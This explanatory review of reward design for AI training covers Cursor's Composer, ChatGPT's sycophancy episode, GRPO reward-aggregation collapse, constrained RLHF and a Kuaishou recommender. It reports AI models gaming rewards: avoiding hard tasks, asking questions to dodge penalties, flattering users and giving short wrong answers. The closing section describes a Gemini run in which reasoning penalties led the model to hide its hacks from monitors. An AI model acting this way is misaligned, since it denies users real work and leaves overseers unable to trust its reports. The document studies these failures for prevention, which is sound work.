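Many training methods also subtract the average reward, so only better-than-average results encourage a behaviour. If the attempts that stay in the data succeed 80% of the time, training discourages the agent from attempting any task where its chance of success is below 80%. As the agent avoids more hard tasks, the remaining attempts succeed more often and the threshold rises.

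The repaired reward still gives the agent no reason to admit that it can't do a task. Designers could score an honest "I can't do this" at, say, −0.5. Admitting this would then score higher on average than trying when the chance of success is below 25%, and designers could move that threshold by changing the score.

### Questions instead of edits

The second exploit was harder to repair because the behaviour is often useful. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made. It learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit looked risky, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor does want the model to ask about ambiguous requests, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed. Without a fix, the editing rate would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate, though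 Jackson and colleagues don't explain how.

Giving every question −1 would stop the useful ones too. One alternative is to let a question earn whatever the later edit earns, minus a small charge for interrupting the user. With the same +1 and −1 and an invented charge of 0.2:

| Request | Chance of success without asking | Chance after asking | Reward for editing now | Reward for asking first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
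| Ambiguous | 40% | 90% | −0.20 | +0.60 |
| Clear but difficult | 40% | 42% | −0.20 | −0.36 |

Now asking raises the agent's expected reward only if it raises the chance of success by more than ten percentage points. If questions always scored 0, the agent would ask in both cases. The designers would still have to score sessions in which the user gives up after the question, because discarding them would recreate the gap that Composer had used with its broken calls.

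A success rate can also hide this exploit. Suppose users make 60 routine requests and 40 risky ones, and 95% of the routine edits last but only half of the risky ones do. If the agent edits every time, 77 of 100 edits last. If it asks a question instead of making 20 of the risky edits, and never makes them later, 67 of 80 last. The share of lasting edits rises from 77% to 84%, but users get ten fewer of them. Cursor doesn't explain whether its measure of persistent edits is a share or a count, and it would need to track the editing rate either way.

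Cursor has patched its simulated training in the same way. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists extra rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for habits such as creating a to-do list and leaving items unfinished. The team adds more when it spots a new problem. At one point the model began writing long chains of reasoning in code comments, and at another it ignored every tool except the terminal. Each patch addresses a known fault but also adds a term to the reward, and OpenAI's experience suggests first checking what the existing terms were protecting.

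Cursor doesn't price everything at a constant rate. Its penalty for effort, which combines measures such as tokens and tool calls into one quantity x, is

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

where k and q set the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, the first unit of effort costs 0.83 and the hundred-and-first costs 0.10. The model therefore has a strong reason to finish an easy task quickly, but it can work longer on a hard one without a ruinous penalty.

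### Whether real users keep a model honest

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, because every step from collecting data to computing the reward can contain a flaw. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with, because real users want their work done and are less forgiving than a simulator, where cheating earns a higher score. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition. That is true, but the argument depends on a condition that is in doubt.

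The Cursor agent's exploits only partly fit the argument. Users probably disliked the broken tool calls, but the reward left those examples out, so their annoyance couldn't lower it. With the missing edits, the company noticed a falling rate on a chart. Users can correct a model only if their reactions affect the reward or someone monitoring the model notices them.

ChatGPT is a harder case because users in the A/B test preferred HH, the worse model, and came back to it more often. OpenAI's most vocal users exposed the problem on social media within days of the full release, and their complaints led the company to withdraw it. Vocal users aren't a random sample, so the average user may well have gone on liking HH.

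GG, the milder version, lasted longer. The Times reports that ChatGPT continued to act as an echo chamber for some people through the spring and summer, and it found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with the chatbot, three of whom died. The reporting doesn't establish how many of these crises sycophancy caused, but it suggests that users object much more to absurd flattery than to moderate flattery. If so, live feedback would remove the crudest form of a hack and leave a subtler one in place.

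Cursor's claim is more convincing for code than for advice. A program that doesn't run is an obvious failure, and Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Bad advice about a business or a relationship can take months to go wrong, and the person may never connect the result with the chatbot. But a security hole can also go unnoticed in a company's code for years, and a measure of whether edits persist would count the edit that introduced it as a success.

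Frequent updates let a team release a fix the same day it finds an exploit, but nobody can spend days trying out a model that will be replaced in five hours. Small declines can also accumulate if each version only has to match the one before it. If every version made 0.5% fewer edits than the last and the tests detected only drops of 1% or more, the editing rate would fall by about 15% in a week without any version failing a test. Comparing each version with a fixed one from a month earlier would reveal the decline.

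Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for hours before a user looks at the result. Feedback will then be rarer, but they think it will also be clearer, because the user will judge a complete outcome rather than a single edit. That should make it harder for an agent to gain reward by postponing difficult work. But users may also miss more hidden faults, since they are less likely to read all of several hours' work.

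## Experiments on language models: correct answers against short ones

Composer's reward failed because it skipped some failures and scored questions badly. A weighted sum can also fail when every term is accurate and measures something the designers want. Two papers from autumn 2026 show this, mostly on mathematics problems. A program can check each answer to these problems, so researchers can measure how much accuracy a model loses. Both papers study rewards that combine correctness with something easier to achieve, such as brevity. Developers of released language models also combine rewards this way. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), the training of Kimi k1.5 added a separately weighted length reward to the rewards for good answers.

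### How group-relative training works

Both papers mainly use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, often eight. Each answer gets a composite reward R, which GRPO converts into an "advantage":

advantage = (R − group average) / group standard deviation

Training then makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely. If two of eight answers earn a reward of 1 and the other six earn 0, the two have an advantage of +1.73 and the six have an advantage of −0.58. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that problem.

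Because of the division, only relative differences within a group matter. If the two rewarded answers had earned 0.01 instead of 1, their advantages would still be +1.73.

### A run in which the total rose and accuracy fell

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on 10,000 mathematics problems. Each response earned up to one point for each of three things, with equal weights:

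- Accuracy: the final answer matches the answer key.
- Format: the reasoning and the answer are inside the required tags.
- Length: the response has at most 2,800 tokens. The reward then falls steadily to 0 at 3,000 tokens, where generation stops.

Between training steps 35 and 40, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The format and length rewards together must therefore have risen from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2. Responses became much shorter, and short, well-formatted, wrong answers quickly became the most common kind.

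The length reward didn't require such short responses, since it allowed 2,800 tokens. But a response that hit the 3,000-token limit before closing its tags lost the format and length points, and probably the accuracy point. Writing very little was a safe way to earn two of the three points.

The average accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on three standard tests (MATH-500, AMC and AIME) fell from 55.9% before training to 37.5% afterwards, even though the training explicitly rewarded correct answers. But equal weights weren't always harmful. DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base improved from only 8.5% to 15.9%.

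### Different answers with the same total

A sum hides which points an answer earned:

| Response | Accuracy | Format | Length | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, but untidy and too long | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Correct and tidy, but too long | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong, but tidy and short | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Correct, tidy and short | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

GRPO uses only the last column, so it gives the same reinforcement to a correct, tidy answer that is too long and a wrong answer that is tidy and short. Yuan and colleagues call this profile aliasing. A single reward can have the same weakness. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* gives the example of a valid proof and a fabricated argument that get the same score from a flawed evaluator.

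GRPO's division by the standard deviation discards more information. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) considers groups of two answers, each scored on two rewards worth one point each. If one answer earns nothing, the other gets the same advantage whether it earned one point or two.

Aliasing explains why training doesn't distinguish between some good and bad answers, but not why it moves towards the bad ones. Yuan and colleagues attribute this move to what they call shortcut lock-in. They argue that models learn format and length first because those rewards are easier to earn. Once most responses are short and wrong, few groups contain a correct answer for GRPO to reinforce, so the model has trouble recovering.

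### Why the easier reward wins

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this argument in a simple model. A language model can give a short answer, give a careful answer, or do something that earns nothing. Correctness is the primary reward and brevity the auxiliary one, and each is worth one point. Short and careful answers have the same probability, η, of earning both points. A careful answer that doesn't earn both is still correct with probability ρ, which is low for hard problems.

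| Outcome | Chance for a short answer | Chance for a careful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | η | η |
| Short only | 1 − η | 0 |
| Correct only | 0 | (1 − η)·ρ |
| Neither | 0 | (1 − η)·(1 − ρ) |

Take η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, so that careful work nearly always succeeds. The average totals are

short answer: 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.10

careful answer: 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 1.01

The short answer receives a higher total reward than the careful answer, although it is correct only 10% of the time and the careful answer is correct 91% of the time. The difference in reward is 0.09, which equals (1 − η)·(1 − ρ). The short answer receives more whenever η and ρ are both below 1, because brevity is certain, unlike correctness.

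Theorem 1 extends this result from sums to every rule that is symmetric in the two rewards, gives a higher combined reward for one success than for none, and never gives a lower one for two than for one. If η and ρ are below 1, the average GRPO update eventually drives the probability of the short answer to 1. This happens from any starting point, so even a model that nearly always works carefully at first will end up guessing.

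The proof pairs each short answer with a careful one. In a fraction η of cases, both earn two points. In the rest, the short answer always earns one point, while the careful answer earns one only with probability ρ. The short answer never scores lower than the careful one and sometimes scores higher, so its average advantage is higher at every stage of training.

Careful answers can still become more common at first, because GRPO reinforces an answer more when it appears more often. Li and colleagues started one calculation with 45% careful answers, 5% short ones and 50% that earned no reward. The share of careful answers rose before short answers took over. Similarly, true utility rose before it fell in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender example.

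The theorem puts no limit on how long the takeover takes. When both options earn nearly the same reward, it can be extremely slow, and in one of the calculations it took a million updates. The proof also uses the average update instead of the random one that a real group of answers produces.

Whether the takeover is a failure depends on what the designers want. If they value brevity as much as correctness, the short answer is better, with a total of 1.10 against 1.01 for the careful one. If correctness should have a weight of 0.9 and brevity 0.1, the careful answer is worth 0.83 and the short one 0.19. Equal weights are then wrong, even though both measurements are right and nothing is missing from the sum.

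### Why no single weight is safe

Better weights look like the obvious repair. Let w(primary) be the weight on correctness and w(auxiliary) the weight on brevity. Both kinds of answer earn both weights with probability η, so that part cancels. What remains is

short answer: (1 − η)·w(auxiliary)

careful answer: (1 − η)·ρ·w(primary)

The careful answer has the higher average reward if

ρ·w(primary) > w(auxiliary)

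With a weight of 1 on correctness, brevity can have a weight of up to 0.9 when ρ is 0.9, but only up to 0.3 when ρ is 0.3. A training set normally contains both problems where careful work usually succeeds and problems where it usually fails, so a brevity weight of 0.5 would favour careful work on the first kind and guessing on the second.

GRPO's standardisation makes hard problems more dangerous still. Li and colleagues calculated the largest safe brevity weight for η = 0, again with a weight of 1 on correctness:

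| ρ | Limit from average reward | GRPO, starting mostly careful | GRPO, starting mostly short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | none found |

"None found" means that short answers won at every weight down to 0.001. If no answer in a group is correct, only brevity distinguishes them, and the division restores brevity's full influence however small its weight. In the earlier example, the result is +1.73 whether the reward is 1 or 0.01.

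Groups in which every answer is wrong are common when problems are hard. If a group has seven careful answers, each with probability ρ of being correct, and one short guess that is certain to be wrong, the chance that all eight are wrong is one in ten million at ρ = 0.9, about 8% at ρ = 0.3 and about 48% at ρ = 0.1.

Real training shows the same pattern. Li and colleagues deliberately added a reward for any negative final answer, although only about 5% of the problems have one. They trained the smaller Qwen3-1.7B with weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on this added reward. Every run ended with nearly 100% negative answers and an accuracy of 2–3%, compared with 31% when they rewarded correctness alone. Lower weights only delayed the collapse. The larger Qwen3-4B did not collapse when the negative-answer reward had a weight of 0.1, but it did when a brevity reward had the same weight.

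Liu and colleagues saw a milder version of this with a limit of 4,000 tokens. Reducing the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong responses on AIME by at most 1.3 percentage points, and the share changed clearly only at 0.25. A designer who lowered the weight in small steps could easily conclude that the weight had no effect.

### Adaptive weights

Yuan and colleagues' remedy, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), changes the weights during training. For each reward it keeps a running average, a measure of spread and the latest change in the average. At regular intervals it computes three factors:

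- Shortfall = softplus(ks × (average of all rewards − this reward's average))
- Volatility = 1 + λ × spread / this reward's average
- Progress = softplus(−kp × latest change)

Softplus(x) is ln(1 + eˣ), a smooth function that is always positive and grows with x. The constants ks, kp and λ set how strongly each factor responds. AMRP multiplies the three factors together for each reward, then rescales the results so that the weights average 1. A reward gets more weight if it lags behind the others, varies a lot or has stopped improving.

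Suppose accuracy averages 0.2 while format and length average 0.9, each response scores either 0 or 1 on each measure, and none of the averages is changing. With ks = 5 and λ = 1, the new weights are about 2.73 for accuracy and 0.14 each for format and length. A correct answer that is badly formatted and too long then earns 2.73, and a wrong answer that is well formatted and short earns 0.27. With equal weights, the correct answer would earn 1 and the wrong answer 2.

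These are the average results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the three tests:

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| Equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| Fixed weights of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75 | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |

AMRP restored accuracy but lost about 24 points of format compliance compared with equal weights. Most of the loss came on harder problems, where longer reasoning often reached the token limit before the closing tags. On AIME, only 43% of responses had the right format. The plain average of the three scores was 66.8 for AMRP and 75.4 for equal weights, so AMRP is better only if accuracy matters more than the other two. Most people would probably agree that it does in mathematics, but a program that reads answers from the tags would still fail on many of AMRP's responses.

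AMRP doesn't weight rewards by their importance, and it favoured accuracy here because accuracy lagged. *SAW* (2026) reports the opposite order in a task where models call software tools: correctness levelled off early while format was still changing. On such a task, AMRP could move weight away from correctness.

The gain over no training is also less certain than the gain over equal weights. Across the settings that Yuan and colleagues tried, average accuracy ranged from 54.5%, slightly below the untrained model, to 60.7%, which is their main result. AIME contributes a third of the average but has only 30 problems. The researchers ran each problem 32 times, but the model always chose the most likely next token, so the repeats add little information. The model trained with AMRP solved the equivalent of about ten AIME problems, compared with about two for the model trained with equal weights.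 Each main result comes from a single training run.

AMRP did better when the model had to answer questions from supplied documents and cite them. In this task, the citation reward was the easy one to earn. In one example, the answer in the documents was "Rob Davies", and the model cited the right document but described the Department of Trade and Industry without naming him. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the correctness score was 37.4 with equal weights and 65.7 with AMRP, and the citation score also rose, from 81.0 to 85.4. When the three rewards were for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which tend to rise together, AMRP improved the overall score by less than one point.

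### Credit only for correct answers

Li and colleagues' method, Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG), gives no credit for brevity unless the answer is correct. With one auxiliary reward, its formula is

R = correct × (1 + λ × short) / (1 + λ)

where "correct" and "short" are each 0 or 1, and λ, a separate constant from AMRP's, sets how much brevity adds. The next table compares TAG with a plain sum and with a rule that pays only when an answer is both correct and short. The last two rows use η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9 again.

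| | Sum | Both required | TAG with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct only | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Short only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average for short answers | 1.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average for careful answers | 1.01 | 0.10 | 0.505 |

Requiring an answer to be both correct and short gives careful work no advantage, because a correct long answer gets no reward, whereas TAG gives it half credit. If a whole group is wrong, TAG gives every answer 0, so GRPO makes no update and can't magnify differences in brevity. By Theorem 2, the average update under TAG leads to the careful answer from any starting point, for any positive λ, as long as careful work sometimes succeeds and η is below 1.

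A designer who knows which reward is primary can use the formula directly. TAG also includes a procedure for choosing the primary reward, or "anchor":

1. Train a separate copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps.
2. Measure how much more likely each copy finds its own text than the original model does, averaged per token.
3. Take the reward whose copy has changed least as the anchor.
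4. Discard the copies and train the original model with the TAG formula.

The reasoning is that shortcuts are improbable under the original model, which would almost never answer every problem with a bare guess. In the main tests, copies trained on an auxiliary reward moved 2.8 to 23 times as far from the original model as copies trained on correctness, so the procedure always chose correctness as the anchor. The procedure could fail with a reward that the model already earns nearly every time. Training on that reward would hardly change the model, so it would become the anchor and exclude almost nothing. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small change doesn't guarantee that a reward matches what the designers want.

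Months earlier, Liu and colleagues had already tested rewarding brevity only when an answer is correct, on DeepSeek-R1-7B together with their own training method, GDPO. Accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, and the share of responses over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. The original model had exceeded the limit 85.6% of the time, so most of the reduction remained. The change also made the effect of the length weight predictable, as lowering the weight steadily increased the number of long responses.

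### How the methods compared

Li and colleagues trained two Qwen models for 500 steps on hard mathematics problems, with an auxiliary reward for responses under 200 tokens. Pass@4 is the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of four attempts.

| Training | Pass@4, Qwen3-1.7B | Pass@4, Qwen3-4B | Average tokens, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.140 | 0.076 | 497 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.634 | 310 |
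| Equal weights | 0.138 | 0.220 | 9 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.213 | 9 |
| Both required | 0.142 | 0.219 | 9 |
| Each reward normalised (MO-GRPO) | 0.151 | 0.217 | 9 |
| Constraint on brevity | 0.140 | 0.222 | 9 |
| TAG | 0.453 | 0.581 | 175 |

With equal weights, Qwen3-4B ended up writing about nine tokens per response, just enough for a bare guess. A single attempt was right 20.7% of the time and four attempts solved only 22.0% of problems (pass@4), so the model must have made nearly the same guess each time. With TAG, pass@4 was 58.1%, about five points lower than for the model trained on correctness alone, and responses were 44% shorter than that model's.

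The untrained models' scores are misleadingly low. Their responses averaged nearly 512 tokens, the maximum allowed, so the limit probably cut off many of them before they were finished. Such a tight limit also favors short guesses from the start.

#### Normalising each reward

MO-GRPO (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) standardises each reward within the group before adding them up, so that a reward that varies much more than another doesn't dominate the sum. In the paper's tests, a model had to translate English into readable Chinese. With ordinary GRPO, 68.7% of its outputs weren't in Chinese, because text in other languages scored well on the readability measure. MO-GRPO reduced the figure to 5.6%, and ordinary GRPO with a large penalty for non-Chinese output reduced it to 1.2%.

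In Li and colleagues' brevity tests, the problem was that one reward was so easy to earn. Equalising the rewards' spreads doesn't change that and can make matters worse. Suppose a group has six correct long answers, one wrong long answer and one wrong short guess. Ordinary GRPO gives the guess and each correct answer the same advantage, +0.38. MO-GRPO gives the guess +0.91 and each correct answer only +0.20, because standardisation magnifies a reward that only one answer earned.

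Theorem 1 doesn't cover MO-GRPO. In Li and colleagues' calculations, MO-GRPO could keep the careful answer when the two goals were compatible enough and training started from mostly careful work.

GDPO also normalises each reward separately, then rescales the combined advantages across the whole batch of problems. Liu and colleagues argue that this preserves differences between answers that summing the rewards first would hide. It often does, but one of their examples is mistaken. They describe a group of three answers in which two earn only one reward and the third earns only the other. Each answer's two normalised rewards are equal and opposite, so with equal weights they cancel and every answer gets an advantage of 0.

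GDPO did help in tests with looser length limits. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment with equal weights, switching from GRPO to GDPO raised accuracy from 37.5% to 52.5%. PPO, an older training method, reached 54.3%, so the severe collapse depended partly on GRPO as well as on summing the rewards. A 200-token target also rules out many careful solutions that a limit of nearly 3,000 tokens allows.

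#### Constraining the easier reward

The constrained method raised the weight on brevity while fewer than half of responses were short, and lowered it once more than half were. The weight then fell to zero within about twenty steps, so the model trained on correctness alone for the rest of the run. Qwen3-4B still ended with nine-token guesses. This is strong evidence for lock-in. By the time the harmful incentive disappeared, the model apparently no longer wrote enough long solutions for GRPO to reinforce.

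The constraint applied to brevity and set no minimum for correctness, so the result says little about constraints that protect the main objective.

#### Other models and tasks

The brevity results were less dramatic on two Llama models, where the target was 128 tokens. Some runs with equal weights or the both-required rule kept accuracy at 55–62% because the models fit their reasoning into the limit, and the constrained method stayed above 60%. TAG reached 65.7% on the smaller model and 62.7% on the larger one, but training on correctness alone gave 76.6% on both. TAG still loses considerable accuracy when brevity really conflicts with good work.

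On Qwen3-30B, the largest model tested, training with equal weights and the negative-answer reward matched correctness-only training for most of the run. Its accuracy then collapsed to 4.4%, while TAG finished at 71.1%.

In programming tests, the auxiliary reward went to programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds. For Qwen3-4B, pass@4 was 0.593 with correctness alone, 0.350 with equal weights and 0.595 with TAG. The model trained with equal weights often wrote fast programs that gave wrong answers. TAG's programs ran about 11% faster on average than those from correctness-only training. In one case, the model trained with TAG replaced a slow nested loop with a single pass through the data.

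### Without an answer key

TAG works in these tests because its anchor, an answer key or a set of program tests, is almost always right. TAG protects whatever the anchor measures, so if a deployed assistant used thumbs-up clicks as the anchor, a short, flattering answer could earn the full reward.

TAG also assumes that one objective takes priority over the others. But an assistant should both give correct information and avoid dangerous advice, and success at one shouldn't excuse failure at the other. Li and colleagues leave cases with several primary objectives to future work.

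The collapse also occurs outside mathematics and code. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports it in agents trained on simulated household and shopping tasks, after the researchers added a prediction reward at each step with a weight of only 0.1. But all these experiments use a fixed set of tasks. Requests to a live service change, so a weight that was safe last month could fail when users bring harder problems.

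As with ChatGPT's flattery, users would probably object to a complete collapse much sooner than to a milder loss. TAG's correct answers were much shorter than those from correctness-only training, but checking the final answer doesn't show whether the missing text was repetition or steps a student needed to follow the solution.

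## Limits, priorities and other replacements for weights

TAG doesn't cover services with several primary objectives. For these, researchers have proposed limiting some measures, ranking the objectives by priority, or keeping the system close to behaviour that people already trust. Each proposal replaces the weight with another number that someone has to choose.

### Limits and the weights behind them

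A constrained system maximises one measure subject to limits on others. For the invented assistant with the five-term reward, the operator could remove the safety term and require

incident rate ≤ 0.001

Policy B, with an incident rate of 0.004, fails however long its sessions are. Policy A passes with a rate of exactly 0.001, and nobody has to justify a weight of 50. But policy C also passes, because it has the same incident rate as A, and it outscores A despite leaving many more problems unsolved. Excluding C would require a second limit, on the share of problems solved.

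A guardrail metric applies such a limit to finished candidates. A constraint applies it during training, usually through a Lagrange multiplier. This is a weight, written λ, that the training process adjusts by itself:

training reward = R − λ·(incident rate − 0.001)

The multiplier λ rises while the incident rate is above the limit and falls while it is below, but it never goes negative. Suppose λ starts at 0 and each round adds 1,000 times the excess. Without the safety term, B scores 0.149 more than A. B exceeds the limit by 0.003, so λ grows by 3 per round. After 17 rounds λ reaches 51, which is past the weight of about 50 at which A overtakes B. The designer no longer has to work out that weight by hand.

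The system uses B during all 17 rounds. That does no harm in a simulator, but a company that trains on live users, as Cursor does, would expose them to B's incidents while the multiplier adjusts.

With a looser limit of 0.002, the solution is to use B for a third of sessions and A for the rest, which gives an average rate of exactly 0.002. No fixed weight can single out this mixture, but people who get B still face four incidents per thousand sessions. The example also shows that an optimiser will allow incidents up to the limit if that makes sessions longer.

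Luck affects short tests of a limit too. In a test of 1,000 sessions, A would have two or more incidents, and fail, about 26% of the time. B would have at most one, and pass, about 9% of the time. In a test of 10,000 sessions, B would almost certainly fail, but A would still fail about 42% of the time because its true rate is exactly at the limit.

### Limits on harmful answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using a reward model that predicts what people would prefer. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, because a single overall preference mixes the two. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed reply is more helpful but a refusal is more harmless. Crowdworkers agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7%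 for a single overall preference.

The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmlessness judgements. The cost model scores harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below. Training then maximised helpfulness while a multiplier rose or fell with the average cost.

After three rounds, the share of harmful answers on test prompts fell from 53.08%, for the small open model Alpaca-7B, to 2.45%. Human judges also found the final model considerably more helpful. These gains can't all be attributed to the constraint, because each round also added new human judgements, and the later rounds added prompts from people deliberately trying to provoke harmful answers.

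Dai and colleagues provided better evidence by comparing the moving multiplier with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. The two lowest weights favoured helpfulness too much, and the three highest favoured harmlessness too much. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but when GPT-4 judged the answers, they improved the model less than the moving multiplier did.

The researchers originally wanted every answer to have a cost below zero. Because that is hard to guarantee, they limited the average cost instead, with an adjustable margin. Suppose nine answers have a cost of −2 and one has a cost of +8. The average is −1, so the model meets a limit of zero even though one answer is clearly harmful. The very harmless answers offset the harmful one, which is the kind of trade the constraint was supposed to prevent. The cost model also makes mistakes. The version they used to compare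 all their models correctly classified about 86% of answers as safe or unsafe.

Later work tries to fix several of these weaknesses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee how likely the trained model is to meet its limit, and proposes a constraint that should hold with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another method, RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of its average. The method the paper itself proposes leaves the model unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model writes, so an operator could presumably tighten a limit without retraining. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty, which again raises the question of how large the penalty should be.

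### Too much of a good reward

An operator can also limit a reward it wants to raise. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how similar a reply's wording was to a human reply's, and the other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking or informing. When the researchers trained on either reward alone, a separate quality score rose and then fell. They call the reward value at which the quality score peaked a proxy point.

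The two rewards are correlated, so training on one also affects the other. The researchers fitted a surface to the results and looked for the best pair of values, which differed from the two separate turning points. Their most successful method keeps the model as close as possible to the original while both rewards settle at these values. If a reward rises above its target value, its multiplier becomes negative and training pushes the reward back down.

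This method beat fixed weights when the researchers gave each approach ten tuning runs. It also held up better when they trained for three times as long. A version that maximised the weighted sum while holding each reward below its ceiling did worse, probably because those two goals conflict and make training unstable.

An operator could apply the same idea to session length by aiming for an average of about twenty minutes instead of the longest sessions possible. But the targets need to be accurate. In the GPT-2 tests, moving both targets up or down by 10% gave worse results, and finding the right values required some access to the true objective. Moskovitz and colleagues used an average of other automatic text measures in place of the true objective, so their results don't establish that people would prefer the constrained model's replies.

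The usual way of adjusting multipliers guarantees convergence only for the average over training. The final policy, which operators normally release, may keep alternating between meeting and violating a limit. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses this problem for models with several objectives, each with its own minimum.

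### A constrained feed at Kuaishou

*Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation* (Cai, Xue and colleagues, 2023) describes a constrained recommender that has run in a live short-video app. The researchers, most of whom worked at the Chinese company Kuaishou, designed it to maximise watch time subject to minimum levels of likes, follows, comments, shares and similar responses.

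Ordinary multipliers worked badly because the app observes watch time for every video, while other responses are rare. In a public dataset that the researchers used for offline tests, viewers liked 1.61% of videos, commented on 0.24% and marked 0.048% with "hate". A single model that predicts the total learns mostly about watch time. The table compares three methods with a policy that imitates the app's logged recommendations:

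| Method | Watch time | "Hate" responses |
|---|---|---|
| One model predicts the weighted total | +1.70% | +28.1% |
| Separate models, then a weighted total | +1.14% | −8.5% |
| The researchers' two-stage method | +2.23% | −18.8% |

The first two rows are relevant to operators with a safety term, because even a well-chosen weight on a rare event does little if the model that learns from the total can't predict the event.

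The two-stage method first trains a policy purely on interactions. It then trains the main policy on watch time while keeping it close to the first one. When there is only one such earlier policy, the solution is

chance of a video ∝ (chance under the interaction policy) × exp(watch-time advantage / λ)

Suppose the interaction policy shows one video 80% of the time and a second video 20% of the time, and the second has a watch-time advantage of 1. With λ = 5, the main policy still shows the first video 77% of the time. That share falls to 60% with λ = 1 and to 35% with λ = 0.5.

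Kuaishou compared these methods on live users with its existing ranking model, which learned from the sum of all responses:

| Method | Watch time | Shares | Downloads | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined reward | +0.309% | −0.707% | +0.153% | −1.313% |
| Interactions only | +0.117% | +5.008% | +1.952% | −0.101% |
| Two-stage method | +0.379% | +3.376% | +1.733% | −0.619% |

The two-stage method gained the most watch time and kept much of the improvement in shares and downloads, and the company fully launched it. Cai and colleagues consider a change of 0.1% in watch time or 1% in interactions significant on this platform, so the fall in comments is too small to count as significant.

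In practice, the method never sets a minimum number of comments. It only penalises distance from a policy that gets interactions, which is a softer restriction than the original problem's. All three methods would have failed a strict rule of "no fewer comments than before". As a proxy, watch time also has the same weakness as session length, and minimum levels of likes and shares don't measure whether people were glad they stayed.

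### Meeting a limit by hiding the harm

An operator can only limit the harm it detects:

detected incident rate = true incident rate × share detected

Policy B causes 4,000 incidents per million sessions. If the operator's detector catches a quarter of them, the detected rate is 0.001 and B meets the limit. A policy can therefore meet the limit by causing fewer incidents or by causing incidents that are harder to detect, and training rewards both equally. Raising the multiplier also increases the reward for concealment.

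Google has described a training run in which something similar happened. A penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the run to explain why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes there. The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*:

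| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | −61% |
| Signs of reward hacking in the solutions | +26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the signs of hacking are a fair guide to the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start of this run, there were about 126 at the end. By the same rough calculation, silent hacks rose from 11 to 46, about a fourfold increase. Yet anyone who judged the run by how openly the model discussed shortcuts would have seen a great improvement.

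The run was small and not part of any released model. In a comparable run, Google excluded the model's reasoning from the penalty, and the model mentioned hacking at about the same rate throughout. The penalty therefore probably caused the decline in mentions in the first run. The comparison is weaker evidence about why hacking itself increased.

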